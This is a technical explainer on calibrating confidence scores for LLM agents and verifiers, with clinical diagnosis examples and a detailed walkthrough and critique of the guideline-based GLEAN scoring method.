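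The removal test is a little unfair because many exam questions test recall of a fact. If that fact is missing from the options, a model that can recall it might reasonably reject "insufficient information" too. This could explain some of the wrong choices, but it doesn't explain the high confidence in them.

### Fitting scores to outcomes

To turn scores into probabilities, someone has to compare them with known outcomes. A calibrator is a small model that learns the correction from labelled cases. The usual ones work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds, and then convert the result back to a probability with the function σ:

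logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T, which must be positive:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

This matters for Verifier A from the opening example, which gave five right decisions a score of 0.95 and five wrong ones 0.85. The best-fitting temperature, about 4.7, lowers these scores to 0.65 and 0.59, so the wrong decisions are still rated more likely right than wrong.

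Platt scaling is logistic regression on the logit of the score, and it adds a second number, b, that moves all the scores up or down:

g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Fitting a and b means minimising the same loss that trains an outcome reward model, with g(s) in place of the model's score. Platt scaling can bring Verifier A's 0.85 below 0.5, but with only ten cases it overcorrects. Because the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, a steeper slope always fits better, so a grows without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1, which is more certainty than ten cases can justify.

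The Bayesian form of logistic regression avoids this. It starts from a prior, typically a normal distribution centred on zero for each of a and b, which makes extreme values unlikely. The labelled cases turn the prior into a posterior distribution, in which values that fit the cases get more weight. The calibrated probability is the average over that posterior:

p = E[σ(a × logit(s) + b)]

If three equally plausible pairs of a and b give a case probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, its final probability is their average, 0.83. With few labelled cases, the plausible pairs differ a lot, so the average stays moderate. GLEAN's calibrator averages in this way and learns from 100 labelled trajectories.

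### What recalibration can't repair

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof that applying an increasing function g to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Because g(s₁) is greater than g(s₂) exactly when s₁ is greater than s₂, every pair of decisions keeps its order, and AUROC depends only on that order. Temperature scaling is always increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive.

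Recalibration therefore can't supply missing knowledge. Suppose a verifier uses the same false rule as the agent, that a normal white-cell count excludes appendicitis, and scores a diagnosis based on that rule at 0.9, the same as a sound diagnosis. A calibrator can lower both scores to 0.6, but it can't give the two diagnoses different scores.

GLEAN's ablation tests are consistent with this. Calibration cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.04 but barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.855 to 0.857. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the guideline with an empty text, the calibrated scores still had an ECE of only 0.09 but an AUROC of 0.63.

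*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a score based on the probabilities that coding agents gave their own output was calibrated. For one agent, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters working at a command line, the ECE was 0.006 and the AUROC was 0.48. The agent succeeded in 22.5% of its runs. Stating 22.5% for every run would have given a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 0.175 for the calibrated scores. In practice, the scores were like Verifier B's: they were almost perfectly calibrated but did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

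### Lowering confidence without labelled cases

Labelled cases are expensive, so a way to improve calibration without them would be useful. Martinez (2026) tested one such method, called MARC, in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*. Four copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 answer a medical exam question, one each as a lung specialist, a cardiologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. Each copy writes an answer, an explanation and a confidence score C.

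The model then turns the explanation into four factual questions and answers each one twice, once with the explanation in view and once without. If I is the share of questions on which the two answers disagree, the specialist's new confidence is

S = C × (1 − I)

With C at 0.9 and one disagreement in four, S is 0.675. The answer with the largest total S wins. Martinez ran the system with and without each part, mostly on questions that had divided the specialists. These are the results for 250 questions from MedQA:

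| Configuration | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with consistency checks | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with consistency checks | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

Martinez concludes that the consistency checks drive calibration and that multi-agent reasoning drives discrimination. The claim about calibration is well supported. Across four sets of questions, the checks alone cut a single specialist's ECE by 31% to 51%, but they lowered its AUROC on three of the four. An explanation that is consistent but wrong keeps its high score.

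The second half is less certain. Using four specialists without checks raised AUROC on every set, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. Adding the checks then raised it by more than the specialists alone had on three of the four sets, so the two parts seem to improve discrimination together. With 100 or 250 questions, differences this small could also be due to chance.

Much of the improvement in calibration also came from lowering confidence overall. The full system's average confidence was between 0.55 and 0.57 on all four sets, although its accuracy ranged from 44% to 59%. A reduction of this size suits a small model that is right about half the time. It would probably worsen the calibration of GPT-5, which was slightly underconfident in the normal test above. The full system also took about seven times as long as a single specialist.

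### From single steps to whole runs

As the two-step example in the opening section showed, calibrated steps don't add up to a calibrated run. Lin and colleagues give the exact relation for two steps. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each is right and ρ is the correlation between them, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both chances at 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.16ρ, and the step scores don't reveal ρ.

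For longer runs, one kind of multiplication is valid. Let qₜ be the chance that step t is right given that every earlier step was right. Then

P(all right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

An ordinary step score averages over all runs, including those that had already gone wrong, whereas qₜ covers only runs that were free of errors before step t. When errors cluster, qₜ is higher than that average, so the product of ordinary scores underestimates the chance that a whole run is correct. Estimating qₜ directly takes a lot of data because fewer error-free runs remain at each step. If every qₜ is 0.95, only about 358 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 20 steps.

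Even the correct product of the step probabilities can misstate the chance of final success, because agents can recover from faulty steps. An agent that requests a useless test and then the right one may still reach the right diagnosis. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for the final result, separately at each point in the run. Among runs that score 0.7 after step five, 70% should eventually succeed, and the same should hold for runs that score 0.7 after step ten.

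The experiments suggest that this separation is needed. Agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Errors clearly clustered in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act and observe the results. The clustering was much weaker in chains of linked questions, where it appeared in only one of four conditions.

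The direct solution is to fit a calibrator to whole runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed 48 features from the probabilities that the agent's model gave the tokens it generated. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of success. Because it uses many features, it can reorder the runs and raise AUROC, which a one-dimensional map can't.

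They tested it on eight benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The last row is for the version that keeps only the most useful features.

| Score | GPQA, ECE | GPQA, AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam, ECE | Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability at the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
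| Calibrator for whole runs | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

(Temperature scaling shifts the AUROC slightly here, probably because the cross-validation fitted a different T to each part of the data.)

On GPQA, the calibrator improved both ECE and Brier score. On Humanity's Last Exam, it lowered ECE mainly by learning that the agent was usually wrong, and it learned little about which answers were right. The reported ECE and Brier scores imply that the agent got only about one question in ten right. Temperature scaling can't bring a confidence score from above 0.5 down to 0.1, so it left a large error. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.1 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.09, and the calibrator's was 0.090.

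The calibrator needs few labels. On simple factual questions, with 100 to 400 runs, its error was lower and varied less than that of neural networks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of cases, so an ECE of 0.03 is smaller than the likely error in the labels.

Mammen and colleagues instead examined the internal state of the agent's model. Their main method records this state at the end of each action, averages the states over the run and trains a logistic regression on the averages to predict success, then adjusts the predicted probabilities with Platt scaling. A second method measures how far the internal state moves between steps. They compared both methods with the 48-feature calibrator on 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, using three small coding models.

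One of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task. For the largest model on database queries, AUROC was 0.62 with calibrated token probabilities, 0.74 with the 48 features and 0.84 with the internal states. Calibrated token probabilities had the lowest, and therefore best, ECE at 0.018, compared with 0.052 for the 48 features and 0.055 for the internal states, so choosing by ECE would have meant picking the least informative score. The internal methods require access to the model's weights, and a hospital would also need labelled runs from its own agent. Neither study tested clinical agents.

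### When the base rate changes

A calibrator's probabilities depend on the base rate in the cases used to fit it. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated on cases where half of an agent's decisions are right. The odds that a decision with that score is right are 4 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 without the score, so the score multiplies the odds by 4.

If 90% of decisions are right, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. If only 20% are right, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. The same score can therefore mean near certainty with one agent and a coin toss with another. In general, with π for the base rate,

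logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

The formula assumes that only the base rate changes, while the distribution of scores within each group, right decisions and wrong decisions, stays the same.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam. Its ranking was as good as that of a calibrator trained on that exam (AUROC of 0.645 versus 0.644), but its probabilities were much less accurate (ECE of 0.504 versus 0.031). A much lower base rate of success on the harder exam would produce this pattern. A calibrator transferred without loss between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions on which agents behave similarly.

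*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests how far the base-rate formula can correct such errors. Cao used a program that watches a coding agent and stops the run once it estimates the chance of success, or of failure, at above 95%. Using 4,989 runs on 500 tasks, Cao trained the program on nine agents and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been the one left out of training.

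When the program predicted failure, its average confidence was 0.106 higher than the share of runs that failed. Correcting for the new agent's base rate reduced this gap to 0.042. For GPT-5 mini, predictions of success had an average confidence of 0.97 but came true 78% of the time. The correction reduced that gap only from 0.19 to 0.14.

Gaps of 0.14 for GPT-5 mini's successes and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.6's failures persisted in a stricter test that left two agents out of training at a time. Cao found no broad differences among the other agents, and a second benchmark didn't confirm the two exceptions. So a calibrator may work for most new agents but fail badly for one, and a hospital would discover this only by checking that agent. The correction also used each agent's true success rate, which requires labelled cases to measure.

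### Moving a calibrator to a new task

Afrin and Shihab tested transfer between tasks on a larger scale. They had 13 language models judge answers to eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarising and coding. They then fitted calibrators on one task and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations. The table covers the 448 combinations in the main test, which used eight small judges. A calibrator counts as harmful if its Brier score was worse than that of the raw scores.

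| Calibrator | Average change in Brier score | Transfers in which it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

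Platt scaling probably transferred worse because its extra term, b, adapts to the base rate of the old task. In a fifth of the fits, its slope was close to zero, which gives nearly every case the same probability. A base-rate correction that needed no new labels made the results worse, so the tasks differed in more than how often the answers were right.

Platt scaling fitted on another task helped stronger judges less. It did harm in 55% of transfers for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 on average. Fitting on 16 labels from the new task improved Claude's score by the same amount.

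The difference in accuracy between two tasks hardly predicted such failures. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and this fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

A simple example shows why it can't be relied on. Suppose half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. On one task these scores are calibrated. On a new task they are reversed, so answers that score 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers that score 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, and only labels from the new task can reveal the difference.

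Each task had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy. None of the tasks was clinical. Sixteen labels may also be too few where wrong decisions are rare. If 5% of an agent's decisions are wrong, a sample of 16 will contain no errors 44% of the time.

### Warnings about rare errors

A verifier's warnings are also less reliable when faulty runs are rare. More than two-thirds of the runs in Ghafouri's main comparison were faulty, but a hospital would hope for a much lower share. Ghafouri calculated that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

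These figures match Gemma 3 27B, which flagged 85% of the faulty runs and about 2.6% of the correct ones. Applied to 10,000 runs, its rates give:

| | 1% of runs faulty | 5% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct runs flagged | 257 | 247 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 25% | 63% |

The judge is the same in both columns. When 1% of runs are faulty, there are 99 correct runs for every faulty one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than true ones.

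A judge with a low expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set can still give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. The judge with the lowest ECE, gpt-oss 120B at 0.03, caught 96% of the faulty runs but also flagged 14% of the correct ones. If 1% of runs were faulty, about 6% of its warnings would be true. The judge with the highest ECE, gpt-oss 20B at 0.19, flagged only about 1% of the correct runs. At the same fault rate, at least 40% of its warnings would be true, although it would miss 29% of the faulty runs.

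### When to refer a case to a clinician

Once a score is a calibrated probability for the cases at hand, the costs determine the threshold. If a wrong decision costs L and a review costs c, acting without review is cheaper when

p > 1 − c/L

This rule gives the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 in the opening section, and it assumes that the clinician always finds the right answer. If the clinician decides the case alone and is wrong with probability e, the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/L. When an error is five times as costly as a review and the clinician is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.7. On the hardest cases in the Microsoft study, physicians with reference materials were wrong 64% of the time, which would lower the threshold to 0.16. A clinician who sees the agent's reasoning might well do better than one working alone, so a hospital would need to measure e for the type of review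 it plans to use.

Applying a confidence threshold can make results worse if the calibrator was fitted on other tasks. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and gave a penalty of 0.5 for each one they set aside. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. Setting every answer aside would have given an average penalty of 0.5.

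The probability of failure isn't enough to decide whether to intervene during a run. Lin and colleagues compare the expected result of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. Two runs that are equally likely to fail can need different responses. A reviewer can wait if an agent is about to request a blood test that may be unnecessary, but must stop an order for ten times the right dose of potassium before anyone carries it out.

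The cost rule also shows when frequent false alarms are acceptable. When 1% of runs are faulty, a clinician who follows up Gemma 3's warnings reviews about four runs for each fault found. These reviews are worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than four reviews. For gpt-oss 120B, the clinician reviews about 15 runs per fault, so a missed fault would have to cost more than about 15 reviews.

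## How GLEAN scores an agent against clinical guidelines

Medical experts have written down much of the knowledge that a verifier may lack. A clinical guideline sets out which findings support a diagnosis and which tests a doctor should order before making it. Hager and colleagues used published guidelines to list the kinds of blood test required for each of the four diseases they studied. None of the three models that did the stepwise task consistently ordered all the required tests, and one requested pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. A verifier given the pancreatitis guideline could detect the missing test even if it had never learned the rule.

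Guidelines can also be used to train a model. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes Meditron, a medical model trained on 46,469 guideline articles and millions of research papers. When Hager and colleagues gave Meditron all the patient's information, it diagnosed most cholecystitis patients with just "gallstones" and left out the inflammation. This is weak evidence against training on guidelines, because they made up only about 0.2% of Meditron's training text.

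Zhang and colleagues presented GLEAN (guideline-grounded evidence accumulation) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, in a paper now titled *GLEAN*. The method puts the guideline in the prompt of a language-model judge, which rates each of the agent's steps against it. A formula then adds up the ratings and converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

### Evidence as a sum

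The formula starts from Bayes' rule. Let Z be 1 if the agent's final diagnosis is right and 0 if wrong. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a scan report, and takes an action aₜ, such as requesting a test. Let hₜ be the whole record up to and including step t. Every probability below is conditional on the final diagnosis.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the diagnosis is right after step t:

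P(Z = 1 | hₜ) = P(oₜ, aₜ | Z = 1, hₜ₋₁) × P(Z = 1 | hₜ₋₁) / P(oₜ, aₜ | hₜ₋₁)

The same equation holds for Z = 0, with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves the odds. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into addition:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where ℓₜ is the logit of P(Z = 1 | hₜ), and

eₜ = log [P(oₜ, aₜ | Z = 1, hₜ₋₁) / P(oₜ, aₜ | Z = 0, hₜ₋₁)]

Each eₜ is the evidence from one step. Suppose the diagnosis has an even chance of being right, and the next scan report is six times as likely in runs that end in the right diagnosis as in runs that end in a wrong one. Then eₜ is log 6, or 1.79, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86. A routine step that is equally likely in both kinds of run has an eₜ of zero, however sensible it was. Over a whole run of T steps,

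ℓ_T = ℓ₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

This sum is exact. It doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each term already takes the earlier steps into account.

Medicine has long used scores of this form. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* describes one way to build them. Researchers calculate how many times more likely each symptom is in people with the disease than in people without it, adjust these ratios with logistic regression, and add up their logarithms for each patient. They can calculate the ratios by counting how often a symptom occurs in each group, because it is either present or absent.

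An agent's step is free text, and the same scan report followed by the same reasoning may never occur twice. Calculating eₜ requires the probability of that exact text in correct runs and in incorrect runs, given everything that came before. No hospital has the data to estimate these probabilities, so GLEAN replaces each eₜ with a rating of how well the step fits a guideline.

### Choosing the guidelines

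GLEAN searches for guidelines after the agent has finished. GPT-4o first extracts the main diagnosis from the agent's answer, since agents often surround it with other text. A program then counts how many of the diagnosis's keywords appear in each guideline's title. If several titles tie, a small language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the diagnosis. GLEAN keeps the top K guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues used K = 1 and K = 3.

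The guidelines come from the public part of Meditron's collection, which Hernández Cano and colleagues gathered from bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced medical encyclopedia. WikiDoc supplies about nine in ten of the public articles. The search ignores who wrote an article, so a WikiDoc page with a closely matching title can rank above a NICE guideline.

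GLEAN can't score a run before it ends, because its search for guidelines depends on the final diagnosis. The probabilities after each step in the opening diverticulitis example were calculated once that diagnosis was known. To stop an agent halfway, a hospital would have to make it state a provisional diagnosis and search for guidelines on that.

A wrong diagnosis also makes the search return the wrong guideline. If an agent mistakes pancreatitis for diverticulitis, the judge compares its steps with a diverticulitis guideline. This is by design, because steps taken with a pancreatitis patient should fit that guideline badly. The method fails when the findings fit both diseases, a weakness it shares with self-verification.

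### Rating each step

The judge is the same language model as the agent. For every step, its prompt contains the run so far, the new observation, the agent's reasoning and action, and one guideline. The judge must act as a "strict guideline compliance evaluator" and assess only the current step. It should reply YES if the patient's information clearly supports the step and the step agrees with the guideline. It should reply NO if the step is premature, contradicts key facts, skips a required check or isn't the best thing to do next.

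As with P(True), the rating s is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

The prompt has no separate field for the final diagnosis. Until the last step, the diagnosis affects the rating only through the choice of guideline.

In an invented case, a woman has had pain under her right ribs since a heavy meal. The agent reads this history and requests a physical examination, which is a sensible start for suspected cholecystitis, and the judge rates this step 0.8. The examination finds mild tenderness but no fever. The agent then requests an ultrasound scan without first requesting the blood tests for inflammation that the guideline recommends, so the judge rates this step 0.3. The scan shows gallstones and a slightly thickened gallbladder wall. The agent diagnoses cholecystitis, and the judge rates this last step 0.9.

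Some articles in the guideline collection run to more than 100 pages, while the judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests processed about 4,700 tokens per rating, including the patient's history. A rebuilt version of GLEAN therefore needs to ensure that the relevant passage is short enough for the prompt and is in the part the judge reads.

### Adding up the ratings

When GLEAN rates a step against several guidelines, it reduces the ratings to their average and their minimum. For example, a step rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 against three guidelines has an average of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.4. The minimum matters because a serious fault may breach only one guideline, and the average would partly hide it.

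GLEAN converts both numbers to logits and keeps a separate running total for each. In each total, the last step has a weight of 1, the step before it 0.5, the one before that 0.25, and so on:

S = Σₜ 0.5^(T−t) × log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

Zhang and colleagues added this discount to reduce noise from the early steps, when the agent has little information. In their tests, factors between 0.3 and 0.7 worked about equally well.

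With one guideline, the average and the minimum are the same, so the cholecystitis case has a single total:

| Step | Rating | Logit | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, then a request for an examination | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Examination, then a request for a scan | 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.5 | −0.424 |
| Scan, then the diagnosis | 0.9 | 2.197 | 1 | 2.197 |
| Discounted sum | | | | 2.120 |

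A rating of 0.5 has a logit of zero and leaves the total unchanged, while ratings close to 0 or 1 have a very large effect. If the first two steps had ratings of 0.1 and the last one 0.999, the total would be 5.26, more than twice as high as in the table, even though the judge had rejected two of the three steps. A rating of exactly 1 has an infinite logit. This could happen because GLEAN reads only the judge's ten most probable first tokens, which might not include NO. A rebuilt version should therefore limit ratings to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

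The discount also stops long runs from scoring well just because they are long. Without it, eight steps rated 0.8 would total 11.1 and three such steps would total 4.2, whereas the discounted totals are 2.8 and 2.4.

The drawback is that faults early in a long run barely affect the total. In a run of eight steps, the second has a weight of 1/64, so a rating of 0.1 there lowers the total by only 0.03. The judge sees the earlier steps each time and may mark down later ones because of an earlier omission. But its instructions are to assess the current step, and the formula doesn't ensure that an early fault still counts at the end.

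### From the sum to a probability

The sum isn't yet the logit of a probability. The ratings only stand in for the true evidence, and they can be too high or too low throughout. GLEAN corrects this with Bayesian logistic regression, fitted on 100 labelled trajectories:

p = E[σ(w₁ × S_avg + w₂ × S_min + b)]

S_avg and S_min are the two running totals. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the intercept b have normal priors centred on zero. A sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws 2,000 sets of their values from the posterior, and p is the average over those sets. The intercept takes the place of ℓ₀ in the exact sum, so it depends on how often the agent was right in the labelled cases.

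Suppose the calibrator for the cholecystitis case has a weight of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. Using this one pair of values instead of 2,000 draws gives

p = σ(0.8 × 2.12 − 0.5) = σ(1.196) = 0.77

The same calculation gives 0.65 when the run stops after the history and 0.35 when it stops after the examination. The scan accounts for most of the final score.

The 100 labels record only whether the final diagnosis was right. Nobody labelled the individual steps, which saves a great deal of expert work compared with training a process reward model. The judge rates how well the agent followed the guideline, but because the calibrator is trained on these labels, it turns those ratings into the probability that the diagnosis is correct. If careless agents often guess right, the calibrator learns to give less weight to their carelessness.

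### Checking uncertain cases again

When the probability is close to 0.5, GLEAN collects more evidence, a stage that Zhang and colleagues call active verification. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probability:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues run a second check when entropy is above 0.5, which with natural logarithms covers probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The cholecystitis case, at 0.77, has an entropy of 0.54, so it qualifies. A wrong diagnosis that scores 0.95 doesn't, so active verification can't help with GLEAN's high-confidence mistakes.

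In the second check, the judge first rates every step against the highest-ranked guideline on the same diagnosis that it hasn't used yet. It then rates every step against two guidelines for rival diagnoses. If the steps also fit a rival's guideline well, a good fit with the original guideline is less convincing.

At each step, GLEAN takes the higher of the two rival ratings, s⁻, and subtracts part of its logit from the logit of each original rating:

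logit(s_new) = logit(s) − α × logit(s⁻)

The factor α is 0.2. A higher value, 0.5, separated right and wrong diagnoses slightly better but made the probabilities less accurate.

In the invented case, a plausible rival diagnosis is biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. Suppose the ratings under its guideline are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.85, the highest of any rival at each step. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the ratings under the additional cholecystitis guideline are the same as those under the first.

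The two ratings of 0.5 have a logit of zero and change nothing. The 0.85 has a logit of 1.735, and a fifth of that is 0.347. The logit of the last step therefore falls from 2.197 to 1.850 and the discounted sum from 2.120 to 1.773. The new probability is

p = σ(0.8 × 1.773 − 0.5) = σ(0.919) = 0.71

The case is now slightly more uncertain, but GLEAN doesn't run a third check. A hospital that required a probability of 0.8 before acting without review would have sent this patient to a clinician either way.

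The correction can also raise a score. If the rival guidelines had fitted badly, with a highest rating of 0.1 at every step, the probability would have risen to 0.86.

Using rival guidelines brings GLEAN closer to the exact formula than the basic ratings do. The true eₜ compares how well a step fits a right diagnosis with how well it fits a wrong one. A rating against the proposed diagnosis covers only the first half of that comparison, and the rival guidelines give a rough estimate of the second.

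Both parts of the check change the calibrator's inputs, but GLEAN still uses the calibrator it fitted on ordinary cases. Adding a fourth guideline can lower the minimum rating but never raise it, so the minimum no longer means quite what it did when the calibrator learned how much weight to give it. The subtraction changes the totals in a similar way. This mismatch may be why the expected calibration error rose slightly in the combined tests when Zhang and colleagues switched on active verification. Fitting a second calibrator on cases that had gone through the extra checks would avoid the problem.

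The choice of rivals is harder to reproduce outside a study because it depends on knowing which disease each patient really had. Zhang and colleagues looked at the diagnoses agents had given to patients with the same disease, picked out similar ones and randomly chose two of the guidelines for those diagnoses.

The pool of rival diagnoses may give away part of the answer, because it consists of diagnoses that agents gave to other patients with the same disease. If an agent wrongly diagnoses a pancreatitis patient with gastritis, many of the rivals will be pancreatitis, the correct diagnosis. If the agent correctly diagnoses pancreatitis, every diagnosis in the pool that differs from its answer is wrong. A hospital with a new patient has no such pool and would need another source of rivals, such as a standard list of diseases that cause similar symptoms.

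The extra checks also take time. For a five-step run with three guidelines, the judge makes 15 ratings. Checking the additional guideline and the two rival guidelines adds another 15.

### The two assumptions and the error bound

A calibrator with only two or three adjustable numbers can learn from 100 cases, but it can fit only a simple relationship. Zhang and colleagues set out two assumptions, stated for a single total S, under which such a relationship is enough.

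The first is that S keeps most of the information in the run that bears on whether the diagnosis is right. Let p* be the true probability given the whole run and p_S the true probability given only S. The assumption is

E[(p_S − p*)²] ≤ ε₁

It fails if runs with the same total often have very different chances of being right. For instance, the judge might give the same ratings to a run that reports a laboratory value correctly and one that misreports it.

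The second is that S is nearly linear in the logit of correctness:

logit(p_S) = aS + c + d(S), with a > 0 and |d(S)| ≤ ε₂

Here d(S) is the distance from a straight line. If the assumption holds, raising S by one point adds about the same amount to the logit whatever the starting value of S.

To test the assumptions, Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 partial runs from the larger agent and rated each with one guideline. The totals differed clearly between runs that ended in right diagnoses and those that ended in wrong ones. When they grouped the runs by total, the logit of the share that was right had a nearly linear relationship with the total (R² of 0.943, where 1 is a perfect fit). Without a guideline, the same judge's ratings didn't differ significantly between right and wrong runs and showed only a weak trend.

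This is good evidence for the second assumption, though a high average fit doesn't guarantee a small deviation everywhere. It is much weaker evidence for the first, because grouping averages out the differences between runs with similar totals, and the first assumption is about those differences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating right from wrong runs is necessary for the first assumption but doesn't prove it.

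From the two assumptions they derive a limit on the average squared error of the calibrated probability p̂. With M labelled cases, and with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of those cases,

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ 2ε₁² + ε₂²/8 + O(√((D log M + log(1/η)) / M))

D measures how flexible the calibrator is, and it equals 2 when the calibrator has one slope and an intercept. The proof splits the error into the information lost by reducing the run to S and the calibrator's error given S. Both parts get a factor of 2 because (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y².

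The calibrator's own error comes partly from deviation from a straight line. The function σ has a slope of at most ¼, so a deviation of ε₂ in the logit shifts the probability by at most ε₂/4. Squaring and doubling that gives ε₂²/8. The rest of the error comes from the limited number of labelled cases and is the last term.

The first term of the bound mistakenly squares ε₁, which is already a limit on a squared error, so the printed bound can be false. Suppose every run has the same total S, but half the runs have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. The best probability estimate from S alone is 0.7, which is off by 0.2 in every run, so the average squared error is 0.04 and ε₁ is 0.04. There is no deviation from a straight line, and with unlimited labels the last term vanishes. The printed bound then gives a maximum error of 2 × 0.04², or 0.0032, but the real error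 is 0.04.

The proof supports a bound of 2ε₁, which is 0.08 here and holds. Defining the assumption with ε₁² on the right-hand side would also fix the error. The error doesn't affect GLEAN's scores, but it makes losing information look much less harmful than it is.

Even when corrected, the bound guarantees little with 100 labels. For D = 2 and 95% confidence, the square root in the last term is about 0.35 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. By comparison, always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The proof also covers a calibrator that minimises squared error on one total, whereas GLEAN averages over a posterior and normally uses two totals. The bound is useful mainly for showing what the error depends on, and evidence that GLEAN is accurate has to come from tests.

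### Counting the same evidence twice

In the exact sum, each term counts only what a step adds to the earlier ones. GLEAN's ratings can count the same evidence more than once, because the judge is given the whole history each time it rates a step. A typical story of cholecystitis, for example, may raise the ratings of the first, second and third steps.

Doctors face the same problem when they combine test results. *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a UCSF textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, gives the example of patients with abdominal pain who don't have appendicitis. Those with a fever are more likely to have a high white-cell count too, because other infections cause both. A doctor who treats the two as independent evidence for appendicitis will be too confident.

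The chapter measures the effect with two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in a fetus. One sign is 7 times as likely when the fetus has the condition, and the other is 27.8 times as likely. If the signs were independent, finding both would multiply the odds by about 194 and raise the probability from 6% to 92.5%. In data on 5,556 fetuses, finding both multiplied the odds by only 68.8, which would raise the probability to 81%.

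GLEAN's calibrator can correct some of this. If every run counts its evidence twice, each total is twice as large as it should be, and halving the weight fixes the error exactly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) similarly combines the verdicts of many automatic judges by adding their log-odds and then fitting a slope and an intercept. Adding is optimal only if the judges' errors are independent, but the fitted slope and intercept can remove a consistent bias.

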